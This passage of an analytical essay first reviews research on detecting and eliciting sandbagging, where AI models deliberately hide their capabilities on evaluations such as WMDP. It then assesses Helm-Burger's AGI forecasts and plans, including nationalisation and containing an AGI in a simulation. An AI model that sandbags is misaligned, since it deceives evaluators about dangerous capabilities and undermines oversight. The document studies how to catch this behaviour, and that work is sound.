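Gan and Isola's work also suggests a possible fix. Random changes that helped a model on one task tended to hurt it on others. A model that sandbags on everything might instead improve on many unrelated tasks after a single change, so an evaluator could look for that pattern. This test wouldn't catch a selective sandbagger like Oak.

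Newer methods try to find the mechanism that withholds ability rather than disrupt it by chance. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off a small share of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text. They chose the heads whose connections to related heads weakened most when the model sandbagged. In all four models they tested, this recovered more hidden ability than switching off random heads, and it never lowered an honest model's performance by more than 1.25 percentage points. Noise injection did poorly on the password-locked models in their comparison. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also reports better results than noise injection, using small circuits grafted into a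 model as it runs.

Noise injection still has one advantage over Niyigaba and colleagues' approach, which compares the same model in an honest state and a sandbagging state. An evaluator who could reliably put a model suspected of sandbagging into an honest state would not need that comparison. Noise injection requires only a test and permission to change the model's weights.

### Judging danger from a score

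Li and colleagues suggest using WMDP as a first screen, with biosecurity experts looking more closely at any model that scores above some threshold. This seems about right, because a high score alone is a poor measure of danger. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, and a model can memorise facts without being able to assemble them into a plan. Even good advice may not be enough for a novice to succeed in the laboratory, as Hong and colleagues found. A low score is more reassuring, but a developer can rely on it only after ruling out sandbagging and shallow unlearning. Taylor and colleagues point out that these can amount to the same thing, because a failed attempt to remove knowledge may leave a model that still has it but performs as if it didn't.

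A big jump in the score after adding noise would be strong evidence that the model can do more than it first showed, but it would not establish that the model had held back deliberately. The absence of a jump would prove almost nothing about whether the model has hidden ability.

A model's real ability usually matters more to a release decision than the reason for a low score. For that purpose, the AI Security Institute's best result is more useful than any of its detection methods. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance on the task every time. It also improved some benign models, so it is a good way to measure ability but a poor way to detect sandbagging. The institute's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, still considers detection important, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also warns that perfect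 demonstrations are hard to write for messy, open-ended work, and that outside testers often lack permission to train the models they examine.

That last obstacle doesn't apply to open-weight models, because testers can train them as much as they like before testing them on a benchmark such as WMDP.

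## Forecasts and plans for AGI on LessWrong

*A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay Helm-Burger published on LessWrong in late 2024, is their fullest account of where AI is going and what to do about it. They write that their work on biorisk evaluations gave them strong evidence that civilisation is fragile. Confidentiality agreements and the danger of spreading hazardous information keep them from sharing that evidence, so readers have to judge the essay on its arguments.

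The essay began as an unsuccessful entry in the Cosmos essay contest. Helm-Burger then rewrote it to respond to several other plans for AGI that had just come out. Helm-Burger thought many recent plans were incoherent because they left out key details or assumed events would go a particular way. Their own plan is to nationalise the leading labs, restrict AI to obedient tools for now, build defences against pandemics, and eventually create "digital people", meaning conscious software minds with human values. Much of the plan depends on the predictions that AGI is close and that better algorithms could make it cheap.

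### AGI by 2027

In his undated LessWrong profile, Helm-Burger predicts that cheap, broadly competent AGI will arrive around 2024 to 2027. He also predicts that mainstream machine learning will soon be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

The essay makes a much weaker forecast. It describes a "worst case" that Helm-Burger considered more than 1% likely within five years (by late 2029). In this scenario, AI does nearly all computer work better than an average person, carries out long tasks by itself, starts to improve itself, and controls robots well enough to do most laboratory biology. Agents also become much cheaper, and there is clear evidence that some general models can design weapons capable of destroying civilisation. Helm-Burger gave a smaller chance to more extreme developments in that period, such as a self-improving agent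 that anyone could build on a home computer. They thought all of this was very likely within 15 years.

A probability "above 1%" is almost impossible to get wrong, since it could mean 2% or 90%. Such an estimate is adequate for choosing a scenario to prepare for, but it leaves the profile's forecast as the only one that can be tested soon.

As of December 2026, the early part of the range in Helm-Burger's profile has passed without AGI, but the forecast has another year to run and the end of the range still looks plausible. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, so these models fall short of AGI.

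Parts of the five-year scenario have also come true early. AI agents handle long tasks, write most of the leading labs' code and do a growing share of their research, although people still direct that research. The evidence on weapons is weaker, since even the experts using Anthropic's models in its 2026 exercise produced no fully workable plan.

### What animals suggest about algorithms

AI companies can predict fairly well how much a model will improve if they make it bigger and train it for longer. Helm-Burger points out that these predictions, known as scaling laws, apply only to a particular algorithm and don't limit what a different one could do with the same hardware. Engineers understand computer chips well enough to know that they already run close to their physical capacity, so rewriting a chip's low-level code won't make it a million times faster. But nobody knows of a similar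 limit for learning, and Helm-Burger thinks the speed at which animals learn is evidence that current methods are far from the best possible.

Helm-Burger estimates that in seven years researchers had improved the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, about 1,000-fold. At that rate, a million-fold gain in the next five years seems unlikely. But Helm-Burger argues that the past rate is a good guide only if research effort stays roughly the same. If AI became good at AI research, each advance would speed up the next, and a million-fold gain would be much more believable.

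The essay gives no figures for how fast animals learn. In the comments on *A Path to Human Autonomy*, Vladimir Nesov agreed that learning from much less data must be possible in principle, because people who are blind from birth take in far less data than sighted people and still become intelligent. But he thought a brain probably does much more computation per piece of data. He added that a person doesn't try to learn everything about everything, which is what a language model is trained to do.

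This is a serious problem for the argument, because an algorithm that needs a thousandth of the data may still need more than a thousandth of the computation. Whether somebody could build AGI cheaply depends mainly on computation. Helm-Burger said they had specific estimates of how efficiently parts of the brain compute and learn compared with models that do equivalent things, but did not give the estimates in the exchange.

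### The dispute over a 1,000-fold improvement

Nesov objected mainly to the figure of 1,000. Nesov wanted to measure progress by the compute multiplier, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the computation needed for the same performance, excluding gains from better hardware and larger models. By this measure, Nesov thought algorithms had improved only about 5- to 20-fold since the first transformer. The lower figure came from a published comparison between the original design and a modernised one, while the upper figure was partly speculation.

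Helm-Burger replied that the total was well over 1,000-fold and listed some of the advances behind it, including better ways of selecting training data, new optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training), and more efficient use of chips. Nesov thought half of the list was irrelevant to the compute multiplier and gave a calculation to show that the total could not be so high.

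Meta's Llama-3-405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It used the modernised transformer, which was already about five times as efficient as the original. If the best known methods were 1,000 times as efficient as the original, they would therefore be 200 times as efficient as Llama's:

1,000 ÷ 5 = 200

4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 200 = 2 × 10²³ operations

Somebody could then have matched Llama-3-405B for about $300,000 by running 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six weeks. Meta's training run was equivalent to running about 16,000 of those chips for two and a half months. Nesov knew of no cheap model that came close to Llama's abilities, even though several competent teams with modest budgets had good reason to build one. The closest example was Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model that did very well in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. It still took ten times the computation that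 the calculation allowed, and Nesov suspected that much of its success came from refinement after the main training.

Nesov did not think the leading labs were keeping better methods secret, because Meta had described its methods in detail and they were quite conventional, yet Llama was close to the best closed models. Helm-Burger agreed that the labs did not seem to have any secret advantage worth more than a factor of two. They conceded that they might be wrong about the 1,000-fold total, but argued that the best performance an algorithm can reach matters more than how efficiently it reaches a given level. Helm-Burger guessed that the labs were searching too close to what already worked, though this might be sensible if the labs expected to build an AI researcher that could search more widely for them.

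Nesov won the argument about the past, at least on the measure Nesov chose. A list of promising papers is weak evidence for a huge combined gain, since many improvements disappear in larger models or don't add to one another. The same problem affects a more recent LessWrong comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. It objects that a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. It credits one of the others, an optimiser called Muon, with roughly a twofold gain. The paper's total may well be too low, but multiplying the gains on a list can't give the right one.

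Helm-Burger's prediction that large gains were still to come has been much more accurate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Spread evenly over seven years, Nesov's total comes to only 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year and Helm-Burger's to about 2.7-fold. The comparison is rough because an estimate based on benchmark scores may include improvements that Nesov's measure leaves out.

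Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), also supports Helm-Burger on this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than two and a half times the number used to train Llama-3-405B, though the newer models are far more capable.

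None of this shows that a million-fold gain is coming. At sixfold a year, it would take nearly eight years. The rate would have to rise to about 16-fold a year to get there in five, but that is a much smaller acceleration than Helm-Burger's argument seemed to need in 2024.

### Why Helm-Burger opposes a pause

If progress depends mostly on algorithms, a pause on large training runs could backfire. Helm-Burger regards these runs as a symptom of progress rather than its main cause. A lab that couldn't train a bigger model would use its researchers and chips to find better algorithms instead. When the pause ended, the next large run might produce a model thousands or millions of times more capable. To slow progress, a government would also have to move the researchers to other work, which would be much harder to enforce.

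The argument assumes that people can find better algorithms without much computing power, and Nesov's point about scale is a good reason to doubt that. If many improvements that work in small models fail in large ones, labs need large runs to test which ones work. Kaplan, too, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A pause that let labs use all their chips for smaller experiments might well fail in the way Helm-Burger describes. Labs would find it much harder to get around a pause that also limited experiments.

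Helm-Burger also considers stricter bans. Helm-Burger estimated the speed-up from coding assistants in 2024 at 5% to 20%, and feared that a jump to more than 100% could set off explosive progress. But a worldwide ban on using AI for AI research would have to cover far more than the top twenty or so labs, because a lone researcher might find a major improvement. Banning all AI research would mean controlling access to personal computers everywhere, which Helm-Burger considers infeasible.

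### Nationalising the labs

Helm-Burger's preferred way to delay AGI is for the government to take over the leading labs and make their researchers work on a single government project. Bureaucracy would slow the work, and tight security would make algorithmic secrets less likely to leak. The new models would not be released to the public, so outsiders could not use them to speed up their own research. The project would still probably reach AGI before open-source developers did, and officials could study it under containment and get clear evidence of the dangers. It might also produce powerful, narrow tools for detecting dangerous AI research and self-replicating weapons elsewhere. Helm-Burger thinks this plan would delay AGI by two years, or maybe three.

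A project slow enough to provide a delay would have trouble staying ahead. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. An American project that lost two years to bureaucracy would probably lose its lead, unless it had already built the enforcement tools or China had agreed to slow down.

Commenters on the essay doubted that nationalisation would happen in time. One thought it plausible, but unlikely until the labs had built human-level AGI or were close to it. Another argued that politicians outside the technology world lacked the will and understanding to impose it, so the initiative would have to come partly from a cartel of leading companies. Two years later, the leading American labs are still private.

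Helm-Burger's deeper worry about their own proposal is that a government in sole charge of such a powerful AI might have a decisive advantage over everyone else, including its own citizens. If the president had ultimate control of it, the United States would remain a democracy only as long as the president wanted it to. Helm-Burger jokes about giving the AI to Switzerland, then adds that they wouldn't trust Swiss officials with that much power either. They call for new institutions but admit they have no clear plan for them.

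For international control of AGI, Helm-Burger would prefer a democratic world government, but concedes that creating one in under five years is "a high ask". They expect a long standoff between armed nations to end badly, because any country could secretly defect and gain power quickly. They think domination by one country would be bad, but better than extinction or a catastrophic global war.

This leaves the most immediate part of the plan without an answer to its biggest danger. Helm-Burger argues that the alternatives are worse, but that depends heavily on the claim that a pause would fail. If limits on both training and experiments could work, a government could gain time without taking control of the most powerful AI in the country.

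### Defences against pandemics

The most practical proposals in *A Path to Human Autonomy* are about biology. Helm-Burger would start with an early warning system, such as testing wastewater from aircraft for new pathogens. He also proposes that governments prepare quarantine facilities and emergency communication lines, stockpile protective equipment and food, and improve air filtering in public places.

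After that, Helm-Burger wants research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, along with better protective equipment and sterilisation. They also want to eliminate diseases such as polio and tuberculosis, partly so that attackers have fewer samples to obtain. More controversially, they propose academic virology journals that people could read only with international government clearance. This would make it harder for novices, and for the models they use, to find the key papers. It would also slow down legitimate researchers, including those working on the antivirals.

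Most of these measures would be useful even if Helm-Burger's forecasts were wrong. Clean air and early warning would help against a natural pandemic even if AGI took another fifty years, and they would work equally well against attackers using open-weight or closed models.

### Tool AI and digital people

For the near future, Helm-Burger wants AI to remain an obedient tool that accepts correction. He would let developers use more general agents, but only up to a safe level of power and under strict controls. One commenter thought this underestimated the appeal of agents, and that it is easier to build a general agent that keeps learning with human help than to design a superhuman tool. The commenter's view has fared better in the market, where the leading models now work as agents, alone or in large teams.

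Helm-Burger does not think tool AI can last, because research will spread, hardware will improve, and sooner or later a group that ignores the rules will build a powerful agent. He thinks ordinary people would be too slow to deal with it. Digital people could copy themselves, run faster than a human brain, restore themselves from backups and improve their own minds. If they had a good head start, a rogue AI would have to catch up with them before it could take over.

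*Two paths to win the AGI transition*, which Helm-Burger published by April 2024, presents digital people as a backup in case alignment is impossible or takes too long. The other path is to experiment on a real AGI inside a simulated world with different physics and no mention of humans. Researchers would never communicate with the AGI, would wipe its memory frequently, and would run it slowly enough to examine each step of its thinking. If it broke out of one virtual computer into another, the simulation would shut down automatically. Helm-Burger believed this was probably safe for an AGI somewhat smarter than a person, but not for one of unlimited intelligence.

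The simulation would be a good way to make mistakes safely, but it is very different from how companies build AI. Today's leading models learn largely from human writing, and an AGI that must not know humans exist could not be trained on it.

Digital people would have the advantage of starting with human values. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Helm-Burger argued that an AI that was basically an accurate emulation of a brain would deserve as much trust as a human. But Helm-Burger's own essay explains why starting with human values may not be enough. A person's values stay fairly stable partly because biology limits how much the brain can change. A digital person would have no such limit, and competition could push it to edit away everything that did not help it win. Helm-Burger therefore wants to restrict how fast and how far such minds can modify themselves. Someone would have to enforce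 those restrictions on beings more capable than the enforcers.

Helm-Burger thinks that forcing digital people to work for us would be slavery, and in the short term wants researchers only to study them in controlled laboratories, not put them to use. In the longer term, though, the plan depends on digital people choosing to help defend everyone else. One commenter questioned whether the defender had to be a person, arguing that a benevolent superintelligence would need to understand what people are and what is good for them, but could do so without being one.

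Timing is an even bigger problem. Helm-Burger predicts the first complete scan of a human brain, down to individual synapses, by the mid-2030s, and thinks a working emulation might follow a couple of years later. If AGI arrives by 2027 and nationalisation delays it by three years, digital people would still come several years too late.

Helm-Burger might avoid that gap by building a digital person without a full scan. In the earlier post, Helm-Burger says that published neuroscience already contains enough to reproduce how the brain works, and that an efficient version could run faster than real time on a single server. The post gives no details, and Helm-Burger's only answer to the objection that there isn't enough time is to delay AGI. Helm-Burger also concedes that studying the brain this closely would inevitably reveal better algorithms for AI. The post calls for strict oversight to keep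 those discoveries secret, since a leak could hasten the rogue AGI that digital people are supposed to stop.
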